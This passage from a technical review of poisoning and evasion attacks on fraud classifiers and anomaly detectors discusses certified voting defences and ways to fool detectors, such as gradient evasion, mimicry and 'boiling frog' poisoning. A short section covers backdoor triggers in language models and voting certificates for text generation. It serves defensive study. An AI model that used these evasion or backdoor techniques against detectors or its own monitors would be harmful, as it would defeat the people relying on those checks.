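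Some evidence comes from tabular datasets, which are closer to fraud records. Bena, Anisetti, Ardagna and other colleagues trained several random forests on disjoint parts of these datasets, and the combined forests resisted label flipping well. But the attack had no specific goal or strategy, and attackers who choose which labels to flip could do more damage.

### Attackers who can change only labels

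If the attacker can change only the labels, the members can safely share whatever they learn from the unlabelled examples. Levine and Feizi used this in a second method, SS-DPA. They first trained a network to extract useful features from all the images without using any labels. Each member then used these features and learned only from the labels in its own part.

On half the CIFAR-10 test images, an ensemble of 1,000 members trained this way withstood 392 flipped training labels, while the best earlier certificate covered 175. The ensemble was 89.0% accurate without an attack. With 3,000 members on MNIST, it withstood 645 flips, about 1% of the labels.

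An experiment with only the digits 1 and 7 shows how much the unlabelled images can contribute. The program sorted the images into two clusters by appearance, and each ensemble member received one labelled image. A member gave a test image the same label as its own image if both fell in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly and withstood 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. The ensemble needed the labels only to tell which cluster contained the 1s, so an attacker had to corrupt nearly half of them.

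These figures have little bearing on a fraudster who poisons a bank's data by making payments. The fraudster controls the features of those payments, so if the ensemble's members share features learned from all the bank's data, the poison could reach every member. The relevant certificate is the weaker one for inserted examples.

### Using small random samples

Bagging can also provide a certificate if each member's sample is small enough. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, draw s examples at random with replacement for each member. If an attacker alters r of the N training examples, a sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/N)ˢ. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − (1 − r/N)ˢ of the members and, as in DPA, may move each of those votes from the winner to the rival. Let p₁ and p₂ be the vote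 shares of the two leading classes among all the members that the sampling could produce. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the prediction is safe if

p₁ − p₂ > 2[1 − (1 − r/N)ˢ].

MNIST has 60,000 training images. If each member trains on a sample of 100 images and the attacker alters 100 images, the attacker can affect 15.4% of the members, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 30.7 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% in this setting, for any mixture of 100 altered, deleted and inserted images. In standard bagging, each sample is as large as the training set (s = N), and the lead required to withstand one altered image is 126 points. Standard bagging therefore gets no certificate, since a lead cannot exceed 100 points.

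Jia and colleagues proved that their limit is the best possible without assumptions about how the members learn. In practice, they must estimate p₁ and p₂ because there are too many possible samples to check them all. They train 1,000 members, count the votes and calculate a cautious lower limit for p₁ and upper limit for p₂, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Levine and Feizi calculate that random sampling makes little difference. With 60,000 examples, 200 flipped labels and 50 labels per member, the attacker reaches 15.4% of randomly sampled members and at most 16.7% of DPA's. Levine and Feizi prefer fixed parts mainly because these avoid the estimation error, and they report larger median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two methods also count changes differently, since Jia and colleagues count an altered example once.

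### Getting stronger certificates from the votes

Three later methods improve the certificate by using more information about the members, their votes or the attacker's limits.

Finite Aggregation makes it harder for an attacker to target the members that matter most. In DPA, each poisoned example affects one member, so the attacker can target only members that vote for the right class. Finite Aggregation splits the data into kd smaller parts and gives each part to d members, so that each of the kd members trains on d parts. With k = 50 and d = 4, there are 200 members, each trained on one-fiftieth of the data. A poisoned example reaches four of the 200, the same share as one in 50, but the attacker can't choose the four individually. If three of them vote for the right class and the fourth already votes for the rival, switching the three votes to the rival narrows the gap by six, instead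 of the eight possible if all four had voted for the right class.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports that the share of test images certified rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. These gains are modest, given that the method needs d times as many models.

Run-Off Election, which Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the members' second preferences. In the first round each member votes as usual. In the second, each member votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. Suppose 50 members give 20 votes to "cat", 16 to "dog" and the rest to other animals. DPA can certify this prediction against only two poisoned examples. If 12 of the other 14 members prefer "cat" to "dog", the second round is 32 to 18, and an attacker would need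 to change at least seven votes to reverse it. The final certificate may be smaller, because the attacker could also try to knock "cat" out in the first round or get a stronger rival than "dog" into the second. The method doesn't help in ordinary fraud detection, which has only two classes, so the second round repeats the first.

Collective certification accounts for the fact that the bank trains on one poisoned dataset and uses the result for every payment. The other certificates treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could poison the data differently for each one. The following invented example has five members, three payments and an attacker who can control any one member.

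| Payment | Members that classify it correctly | Members whose corruption would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4 or 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |

Each decision is a 3–2 vote that one changed member could reverse, so checking the payments separately certifies none of them. But no member appears in all three rows, so the attacker can reverse at most two of the decisions, and at least one will be correct.

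Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use an integer program to find the largest number of predictions that poisoning could reverse, similar to the exact search for attacks on trees. This is too slow for a large test set, so they divide the set into groups, solve each group and add up the results. The total can overestimate the damage but never underestimates it. The guarantee covers only how many decisions will be correct, not which ones. That would suit a bank worried about its overall fraud losses, but it would not help a customer who wants to know whether a particular decision is reliable.

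The same researchers propose hash bagging, which lets the designer choose the number of members and the size of their training sets separately. Each of several hash functions splits the data differently into parts of the desired size, and each part trains one member. With 50,000 examples, parts of 1,000 and four hash functions, there are 200 members, and each example is in the training sets of exactly four. Ordinary random sampling sets no such limit, so an unlucky draw could put one example in many members' training sets.

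### Is there a limit for any learner?

A better learning method might tolerate far more poison than these ensembles do. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all methods. If the best learner needs n clean examples to make accurate predictions, then no learner can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The paper proves the conjecture in several cases but not in general.

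To see why the idea is plausible, suppose that only one in every n examples is relevant to a given input, so a learner usually needs about n examples to see a relevant one. A training set of N examples then contains about N/n relevant ones. If an attacker inserts the same number of relevant examples with the opposite label, the learner has equal evidence for both answers.

DPA comes close to this limit. A designer can divide N examples among N/n members, giving each n examples, just enough to be accurate. If all the members agree, the vote withstands N/(2n) poisoned examples, half of the conjectured maximum. If the conjecture is right, better voting rules can improve certificates by a constant factor at most, and larger gains will require members that need less data to be accurate.

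The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. An ensemble whose members each learned from 1,000 labelled images withstood nine poisoned images, while one whose members started with good features and needed only 50 labels each withstood 392 flipped labels. The comparison is not fair, because the attacker in the second case could change only labels.

In fraud detection, a large training set may offer less protection than its size suggests. Suppose a bank has ten million payments, of which 200 belong to a new type of fraud, and a model needs 20 examples to recognise the type. It would need about a million payments to learn the type reliably, so N/n is only ten. A few dozen well-chosen payments could be enough to hide the new fraud from any model.

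### Certificates from 2026

#### Looking inside the members

DPA assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a member's vote, although it may take many flips if the member was trained on thousands of labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each member can withstand, then find the fewest flips that could reverse the ensemble's vote.

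For example, suppose four of five members vote "fraud", and changing their votes takes 3, 5, 10 and 10 flips respectively. The attacker has to change two votes and would choose the first two, which takes eight flips. The prediction therefore withstands seven flips, whereas DPA's formula would guarantee only one. With more than two classes, the number of flips needed to change a member's vote may depend on the new class, but the researchers show that a computer can still quickly find the combination that needs the fewest flips.

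On CIFAR-10, ten members with this certificate withstood up to 26.5% more label flips in the median case than 1,000 members with the older one. This weakens the case for dividing the data so finely, and fewer members would also need less computation. But the main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, an idealised model whose training has an exact mathematical description. For networks of ordinary width, the limits come from an existing method and are much looser. The certificate covers only label flips, so it does not apply to an attacker who inserts new payments.

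#### Graphs

Some models classify the points of a network, such as accounts joined by transfers, using both each point's features and its connections. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found that plain partitioning works badly for such data because it leaves too few labels or connections in each part. On Cora-ML, a standard test graph with seven classes, dividing the labels among 80 members cut accuracy from about 79% to near 40%. With 281 members, each had about four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes. When they divided the connections among more than 50 members, almost no points in each part were still connected.

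Gosch and colleagues let each member fill in what is missing. A member first spreads its few labels to neighbouring points, then trains on the result and adds its own most confident predictions as further labels. If the connections were divided among the members instead of the labels, each member predicts likely new connections. A poisoned label or connection still affects only one member, because each member uses only its own part and data that the attacker cannot change. They report much better certificates on several graphs, with competitive accuracy on clean data.

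They assume that the attacker cannot change the features of the points, since the hash uses these features to assign labels and connections to ensemble members. This assumption is doubtful for accounts that a fraudster owns. But their general proof shows that the certificate holds for any kind of object, not just those in graphs, as long as the rule that assigns each object uses only that object and trusted data.

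#### Text generation

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so ensemble members trained on different parts of the data can vote on each token. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which guarantees that poison cannot change the text at all, from validity, which guarantees only that poison cannot produce particular harmful text, though it may change the wording in other ways.

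Validity, meaning that the output isn't harmful, is easier to guarantee than an unchanged output. Suppose 20 members vote on the next token, with nine votes for the leading token, seven for the second, one for a harmful token and three for other tokens. An attacker can put the second token ahead by changing two votes. Making the harmful token win outright takes six changes, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the top two tokens. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number for any set of votes. Validity is harder to guarantee for longer passages, because each token depends on the ones before it and one early change can alter all the later votes.

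Researchers certified an AI agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. They also tested real backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training data make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a particular trigger. Voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. This is evidence that voting also works in practice, although attacks designed specifically against the vote might do better.

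Voting slows generation because every member has to process every token. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by training only part of the model separately for each member, but this weakened the guarantees.

### Where the protection ends

The biggest limitation for a bank is that the certificate covers a fixed number of examples, not a fixed share of the data. With 50 members, DPA's certificate can never cover more than 25 inserted examples, whether the training set contains 50,000 payments or ten million. A fraudster with a few accounts could make 26 small purchases in a day. Half the MNIST test set withstood 509 poisoned images, but even that is only 0.85% of the training images.

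The certificate also counts each example separately, even if many come from the same person. Exact copies of a payment have the same hash and go to one member, but payments that differ by a penny can go to different ones. If a fraudster sends 50 slightly different payments, and each is equally likely to go to any of the 50 members, about 32 members will receive at least one. The bank could instead hash the account number, which would send all of an account's payments to the same member. By Gosch and colleagues' general argument, the certificate's limit would then apply to corrupted accounts, provided that the fraudster cannot move payments between other people's accounts. This would make an attack more expensive, but someone who controlled 30 accounts could still exceed the limit of 25. Large merchants or customers would also make the parts uneven in size.

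Poison can bypass the partition through anything the members share. Levine and Feizi found a small example in existing code, which rescaled each member's images using averages from the whole training set. They fixed it by calculating separate averages for each part. The same mistake could easily have a larger effect in a fraud detector. If one feature is the merchant's past fraud rate and the bank calculates that rate from all its payments, a few poisoned payments can change every member's inputs. Shared pretraining has the same effect. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees cover only data added after the original language model was trained, so poison in the original training data could reach every member.

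These certificates do not cover evasion. They prove that the poison cannot change the answer for a given input, but an attacker may still change the answer by altering the input itself. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) aims to cover both attacks with one certificate. It trains members on random samples of the data and adds random noise to the features, the labels and the input to be classified. Because of the noise, the members receive similar data whether or not it was slightly altered, and the paper calculates how far the vote shares can differ as a result.

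The certificate lets the defender set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how much each feature and label changes, and how much the final input changes. Adding more noise extends the certificate to larger changes but tends to make the ensemble's members less accurate. The certificate does not yet cover attackers who insert or delete training examples, although making new payments is the easiest way for a fraudster to poison a bank's data.

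## How does an attacker get past an anomaly detector?

An attacker gets past an anomaly detector by making a harmful record look ordinary enough to score below the alarm threshold. The detector has not learned what fraud looks like, so the attacker does not need to remove a payment's resemblance to past frauds, as they would to evade a fraud classifier. Evading the detector can be easier than fooling a classifier, because the attacker can use ordinary records as a guide. Even without querying the detector, someone who has watched normal network traffic for a few days knows roughly which records get low scores.

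### Two attacks on one score

Let A(x) be the anomaly score of a record x and τ the alarm threshold. An attacker who wants a harmful record to pass looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise A(x + δ), where x + δ is a valid record that still does the harm.

The attack succeeds once A(x + δ) is no higher than τ. An attacker who wants to flood analysts with false alarms starts from a normal record and solves the opposite problem:

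maximise A(x + δ), where x + δ is still a normal record and δ is within the budget.

This attack succeeds when the score exceeds τ.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) treats both as a single problem. It sets y to −1 for an anomaly and to 1 for a normal record, then maximises y·A(x + δ) within the budget. If the detector is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient of A and needs no class probabilities.

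### Autoencoders that reconstruct too much

An autoencoder scores each record by its reconstruction error, so it detects anomalies only if it reproduces normal records well and other records badly. Training optimizes only how well it reproduces normal records. A network that copied every input exactly would have zero training error, but it would also give every fraudulent record a score of zero. *ARAE* (2020) shows a less extreme case, in which an autoencoder trained only on handwritten 8s also reproduced a 1 perfectly.

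An attacker can therefore lower the score either by making the record more like a normal one or by finding a nearby record that is still abnormal but that the network happens to copy well.

*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) tests two methods of evading autoencoders that monitor industrial sensors. The anomalies in the data were deliberate physical attacks on a test plant. The first method adds random changes to the readings and keeps those that reduce the reconstruction error. The second uses the gradient to change the readings in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The autoencoders were vulnerable, especially to the gradient method.

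An attacker can get past an autoencoder partly because a small change to its input can change its output a lot. PCA is more stable because it replaces each record with the nearest point that fits the normal pattern. Moving a record by a distance ε then changes its distance from that pattern by at most ε. For example, a record at distance 5 must move at least 2 to reach a threshold of 3.

Goodge and colleagues' defence, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), is meant to give an autoencoder the same property. It adjusts the network's compressed code for each record to bring the output as close to the input as possible. It also divides each feature's error by that feature's typical error, so that a few badly reconstructed features don't dominate the score. The search finds only an approximate nearest point, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold. APAE also can't help with the 8s and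 1s, because a network that can reconstruct a 1 will reconstruct it even more accurately after a better search.

### Image detectors

Cao and colleagues attacked five recent detectors of manufacturing defects. One scores its reconstruction of an image, while others, such as FastFlow and CFA, compare an image's features with those of normal images. On the toothbrush images in MVTec AD, a standard dataset of intact and defective products, the detectors had ROC-AUCs between 85.3% and 100% before the attack. All five fell to 0% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. Averaged over all 15 product types, the best detector's ROC-AUC under this attack was 2.3%.

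An ROC-AUC of 0% means that every defective toothbrush scored lower than every intact one. The attack reached this figure by altering both groups, lowering the scores of the defective toothbrushes and raising those of the intact ones. Most fraudsters control only their own records, so a test that altered only the anomalies would better represent what they can do.

The results also depend on the attack budget. When Cao and colleagues limited the straight-line distance to 0.2 instead, the strongest of the five detectors averaged about 44%. That budget is much smaller, since changing every value in a 256-by-256 colour image by 2/255 adds up to a straight-line distance of about 3.5.

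### Isolation forests

*Nowhere to Hide* (2022), which uses an isolation forest to look for adversarial examples, gives the formula for a record's score as

s = 2^(−E(h) / c(n)), where c(n) = 2[ln(n − 1) + 0.577] − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here E(h) is the average number of splits needed to isolate the record, n is the number of records in each tree's sample, and c(n) adjusts for larger samples taking more splits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) illustrates a normal point that takes 12 splits to isolate and an anomaly that takes four. If these were averages over trees with 256 records each, c(n) would be about 10.2, and the scores would be 0.44 for the normal point and 0.76 for the anomaly.

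An isolation forest, like a random forest, has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to search the split thresholds. Kantchelian's exact search should work here too, because it needs only a value for each leaf and a sum over the trees. With path lengths as the leaf values, it would look for the smallest change that makes the average path long enough to avoid an alarm. An attacker who can see only scores could move one feature at a time towards a typical value and keep each change that lowers the anomaly score.

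### Copying normal behaviour

The idea of copying normal behaviour comes from intrusion detection. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks on detectors that monitor the requests a program makes to the operating system. These detectors learn which short sequences are normal. The attacker pads a harmful sequence with requests that have no effect, until every short stretch of it matches one the detector learned as normal.

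Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied a similar attack on water networks. Local controllers send sensor readings to a central computer, where an autoencoder looks for signs of tampering. The attacker disturbs the pumps or valves and sends false readings to hide it. The false readings have to satisfy

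minimise (1/n) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))², with δᵢ = 0 for every sensor the attacker doesn't control,

where x̂ is the autoencoder's output. The attacker also has to find them before the next reading is due.

Erba and colleagues compared three methods. A replay attack sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. An iterative attack uses full knowledge of the detector. It finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps any that reduce the error, and moves on to other sensors if none do. In the third method, the attacker knows only that the detector reconstructs its input, and can't query it because a query might raise an alarm. The attacker records normal readings, trains a separate autoencoder on them and uses it to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones.

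The table shows the share of tampered time steps that the detector caught. The simulated network has 43 sensors, and the real testbed, WADI, has 82.

| Attack | Simulation, all sensors | Simulation, one controller's sensors | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller's sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 36% | 7% | 64% |
| Iterative | 14% | 34% | 7% | 12% |
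| Attacker's autoencoder | 14% | 34% | 31% | 36% |

Replaying old readings from every sensor works very well, because those readings are genuinely normal. Replaying only some can create new anomalies. For example, yesterday's level readings may show a full tank while today's flow readings show it draining. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. That matches one of their tests on the simulated network, where replay raised the detection rate until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. But replaying one controller's sensors in the same network cut detection from 60% to 36%, so which sensors the attacker controls can matter more than how many.

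The other two attacks need fewer sensors. On WADI, the iterative attack reduced detection to 12% with only four of the 82 sensors. The attacker's autoencoder reduced it to 24% after training on 16 hours of normal data, and the readings it produced also evaded detection by two other types of neural network on the simulated data. The autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds per time step. In a live test on WADI, with control of all the recorded sensors, both attacks hid all five physical manipulations the researchers tried, although the detector had missed one of the five even without concealment.

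These attackers can change the readings freely because false readings don't interfere with the damage to the pumps. Few other attackers have this advantage. A network intruder, for example, has to disguise the same packets that carry out the attack.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used PANDA, an attack that turns 235 packets into an image with one row per packet. PANDA follows an autoencoder's gradient but changes only the 32 columns that encode the time between packets, leaving addresses and ports alone. The altered images evaded the detector, but when they were saved as packets and read back, their scores returned almost to their original, suspicious values. Real timestamps have to be whole microseconds and can't run backwards, and these two rules removed most of the attack's effect.

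Other evaluations stop short of producing real traffic. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes an attack on intrusion detectors that outputs a list of traffic statistics without explaining how to produce real traffic that has them.

### Does it help to combine detectors?

A bank could run several anomaly detectors and raise an alarm if any of them flags a record, though this would produce more false alarms. It would stop an attacker who relies on a weakness of one detector, such as an autoencoder's tendency to reconstruct anomalous records too accurately. It would do less against mimicry, because every detector gives low anomaly scores to typical records.

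*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) tested four detectors, including an isolation forest, on points designed to poison a classifier. At first, at least one detector gave these points the highest anomaly score on every dataset. When the attacker limited how far the points could lie from legitimate data, they almost never got the top score from any detector. The distance limit therefore also helped the attacker against detectors that measure something other than distance. The evidence is thin because the paper tested only two attack points per dataset, and because a point can miss the top score and still raise an alarm.

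An isolation forest is an ensemble, but its trees all measure the same thing in slightly different ways. By contrast, KitNET, the detector inside the Kitsune intrusion detection system, sorts more than 100 statistics about each packet into groups and gives each group its own small autoencoder. A final autoencoder combines their errors into one score. This design is mainly for speed, and *Kitsune* (2018) measures how the number of autoencoders affects how fast a Raspberry Pi can process packets.

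Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, attacked KitNET with full knowledge of it. The attack that changed the fewest statistics altered only 1.38 per input on average. KitNET's structure may help explain this. Unlike the members of a voting ensemble, each of its members receives only a few of the statistics. If only one member scores a packet as anomalous, the attacker may only need to change the statistics that member receives.

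That figure probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Clements and colleagues changed the statistics directly, without producing packets that would generate them. Many of the statistics describe the same traffic, so changing just one or two of them may be impossible in practice. The researchers also didn't attack a single large autoencoder for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ensemble helped or hurt.

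### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is harder for anomaly detectors because developers usually have no anomalies to train on. Erba and colleagues say that it therefore doesn't apply. *ARAE* instead trains an autoencoder on attacked versions of normal data, so that it learns features that small changes can't easily disturb. This makes the detector more robust to changes in normal records than to changes in anomalies, which its training data still lacks.

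Cao and colleagues tried adversarial training on two of their image detectors, CFA and FastFlow, using BTAD, a set of images of three industrial products. CFA's average ROC-AUC under attack rose from 15.2% to 26.4%, but its ROC-AUC on unaltered images fell from 94.3% to 88.4%. FastFlow's ROC-AUC under attack fell from 11.7% to 4.9%.

They compared several other defences on MVTec AD, with the same limit of 2/255 per pixel.

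| Detector | ROC-AUC, unaltered images | ROC-AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CFA, no defence | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Restricted latent space | 46.4% | 16.0% |
| APAE | 64.7% | 29.9% |
| Purification (25 steps), then CFA | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| Purification (100 steps), then CFA | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| AdvRAD | 93.9% | 81.1% |

The second row shows a method from *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), by Lo, Oza and Patel. It restricts the autoencoder's latent space, the set of compressed codes it can use, to the main patterns found in normal data. This leaves an attacker fewer codes to exploit, but it can also discard details that the detector needs. The method did worse than guessing on these images, even without an attack. The comparison may be unfair, because the method was meant to spot whole unfamiliar objects, not small scratches.

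Purification uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images. The defender adds noise to each incoming image to mask the attacker's changes, and the model then restores a clean version for the detector. But a model trained on normal products also tends to remove the defects from the image. Much of the attack survives 25 steps of noise, while 100 steps remove many of the defects along with the attack.

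AdvRAD, Cao and colleagues' own method, uses these repairs. Its anomaly score is the difference between the incoming image and the restored one, so removing a defect raises the score. AdvRAD gave by far the best results, but its ROC-AUC under attack was only about 39% for both cables and pills.

AdvRAD adds random noise, so a stronger attack should average the gradient over many draws of that noise. With 20 draws, this attack lowered the average ROC-AUC from 81.3% to 73.9% on ViSA, a third image collection, and from 63.3% to 46.2% on its candle images. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept much of its accuracy until attackers combined several techniques, so a combined attack may lower AdvRAD's average below 73.9% too.

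Cao and colleagues also offer a certificate, based on averaging the score over many noisy copies of an image. For a straight-line distance of 0.2, it guarantees an ROC-AUC of 98.2% on metal grids but only 12.4% on bottles. The noise it required cut the ROC-AUC on bottles from 99.9% to 66.5% even without an attack. The theorem as stated also has a gap, because it assumes that most noisy copies score above the threshold and concludes that their average does too. If 60% of the copies score 1.1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.66, which is below a threshold of 1. A majority vote among the copies would avoid this.

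A different approach is to choose the detector's training data more carefully. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) protects medical models that predict blood sugar, sepsis or death from patients' readings. An anomaly detector screens the readings for tampering before they reach the model. Patients differ so much that a detector trained on all of them may accept almost any reading as normal. ROAST therefore simulates attacks on every patient, groups the patients by how strongly the attacks affect their readings, and trains the detector only on the less affected group.

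Training on fewer patients can make the detector accept too narrow a range of readings as normal, which causes false alarms. ROAST adds adversarial examples made from the same patients, a technique called outlier exposure. These examples are unlabelled, so they widen the range the detector accepts. Compared with training on normal data from all patients, ROAST caught 16.2% more black-box attacks and 3.93% more white-box attacks, in relative terms. Each round of training took 88.3% less time, not counting the initial simulations. Precision fell only for a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours.

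Choosing the right patients seems to matter, because random groups of the same size did worse, and so did using all patients with outlier exposure. But the gains were uneven. One detector improved by 89.8% on one dataset, which would account for about ten of the 16.2 points if the average weights all nine combinations of detector and dataset equally. Two of the three main detectors were also set to treat half of their training data as anomalous, even when all of it was normal. No hospital could use a detector with that many false alarms, and the gains might be smaller at a practical threshold.

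ROAST's attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to lower its score. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume the same for two extra detectors they designed to catch PANDA. One raises an alarm if at least 16% of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns. It caught 99.7% of the altered images with almost no false alarms, but only 28% for port scans involving one smart bulb. The other looks for unusual timing in the saved packets and caught 98.6%, but those packets had already lost most of their disguise, so the original detector would probably have caught many of them. Both look only at timing, and Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could evade them by changing other fields.

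## How is an anomaly detector corrupted through the data it learns from?

An attacker corrupts an anomaly detector by feeding slightly unusual records into its next round of training, so that the new version accepts even more unusual ones. Operators have to keep retraining the detector because normal behaviour changes, as customers buy new things and companies install new software. The new data has no labels, so operators often train on whatever didn't raise an alarm, which can include the attacker's records.

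An attacker can corrupt the training data without breaking into the database, by sending records that stay below the alarm threshold. A supervised fraud model may learn from the frauds it missed after customers report them, but a detector that trains without labels gets no such correction.

### How fast an attacker can move the mean

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much poison it takes to corrupt the simplest detector, which raises an alarm when a record lies further than a radius r from the mean of its training data. If a harmful record lies 4r from the mean, the detector will accept it once the mean has moved 3r towards it. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current mean, since anyone who can watch the same traffic as the detector can estimate it.

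The attacker does best by placing each poisoned record exactly on the boundary, at distance r from the current mean and in the direction of the harmful record. A record further out would raise an alarm, and one closer in would move the mean less. If the detector starts with n records and keeps every record it accepts, the i-th poisoned record moves the mean by r/(n + i). The total shift is

r[1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r ln(1 + i/n).

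The attacker therefore needs about n(e^(D/r) − 1) records for a shift of D. With n = 1,000, a shift of 3r takes about 19,000 records and a shift of 6r takes about 402,000.

This detector resists poisoning because each new record counts for less than the one before, but this also applies to legitimate records. After a million payments, a real change in customers' habits would barely move the mean. To help the detector keep up, an operator can give every new record a fixed weight of 1/n. Each poisoned record then moves the mean by r/n, so with n = 1,000, an attacker needs only 3,000 records to shift it by 3r. A larger n slows the attack, but it slows the detector's response to real change by the same factor.

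Kloft and Laskov tried to prevent this by changing which old record the detector discards when a new one arrives. Discarding one at random gives the same result on average, while discarding the oldest is no safer and may move the mean even faster. The attacker's first 1,000 records replace original ones that lie behind the moving mean, which shifts the mean by about 1.7r instead of r.

A detector can still be poisoned if it discards the stored record most similar to each new one, though this rule looks more promising because new poison might replace old poison. In simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned records, and faster in data with more features. Kloft and Laskov also attacked this version using real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The detector stored 250 requests, and the attacker never had to replace more than about 35% of that number to get an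 exploit accepted.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

In these calculations the attacker supplies every new record. In practice, ordinary users also send records, which pull the mean back. With a fixed weight of 1/n, a poisoned record pushes the mean forward by r/n. Once the mean has moved by D, an ordinary record pulls it back by D/n on average. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the records, the two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, or

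D = rν/(1 − ν).

On average the mean never moves further than this, however long the attack lasts.

| Attacker's share of the traffic | Largest average shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r |
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r |
| 50% | r |
| 75% | 3r |

The attacker in the first example would need to control three-quarters of all traffic to get the harmful record accepted. This limit is stronger than the one from keeping every record, and the detector can still adapt. The limit is a share of the data, whereas the voting certificates described earlier cover a fixed number of poisoned examples.

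The exploits in Kloft and Laskov's web data resembled ordinary requests in everything except their harmful content, and lay much closer to the boundary, only 0.06r to 0.18r outside it. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For an exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

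Supplying 15% of the requests to a busy website would be expensive for an attacker, but it might not be on a quiet server. Similarly, a fraudster who owns a small shop could generate most of its card payments, even though no fraudster makes 10% of a large bank's. A detector trained only on that shop's payments would then have little protection.

The limit also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all ordinary records. As the mean moves, some of them fall outside the boundary on the far side. They raise false alarms, drop out of the training data and no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the false positive rate at some level α. If the rate goes above α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier version. The largest average shift is then at most

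r[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

This is 0.117r when the attacker controls 10% of the traffic and the cap is 0.5%, only slightly more than the 0.111r in the simpler calculation. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, to estimate the false positive rate before any poison takes effect.

The cap works well while normal behaviour is stable. If customers' habits change suddenly, false alarms will also rise, and the operator may freeze the detector just when it needs to learn the new habits. An attacker could trigger the freeze to leave the bank with an outdated model.

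### The "boiling frog" attack on PCA

A PCA detector treats the directions of greatest variation as normal, so an attacker can poison it by making traffic vary strongly in the direction of a planned attack. The real attack will then leave only a small residual.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a poisoning attack on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The attacker planned to flood one route with traffic and controlled the hub where that route began. In the week before the flood, while the detector was collecting training data, the attacker added useless traffic (chaff) to the same route.

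The more effective method added most chaff when the first link was already busier than usual, which exaggerated the link's natural traffic peaks. The detector missed 4% of the floods on clean data, 8% when chaff increased the average traffic on the route's links by 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%.

In the boiling frog attack, the attacker adds a little more chaff every week. Each new detector is trained on the previous week's chaff as normal traffic, so the next increase stands out less and the attacker never has to make a large jump. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. If the growth compounds, traffic has risen by about 16% by then, more than in the one-week attack, so the higher success rate isn't due only to spreading the attack over several weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009)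 describes the advantage as a trade-off in which the attacker adds less traffic but the attack takes moderately longer.

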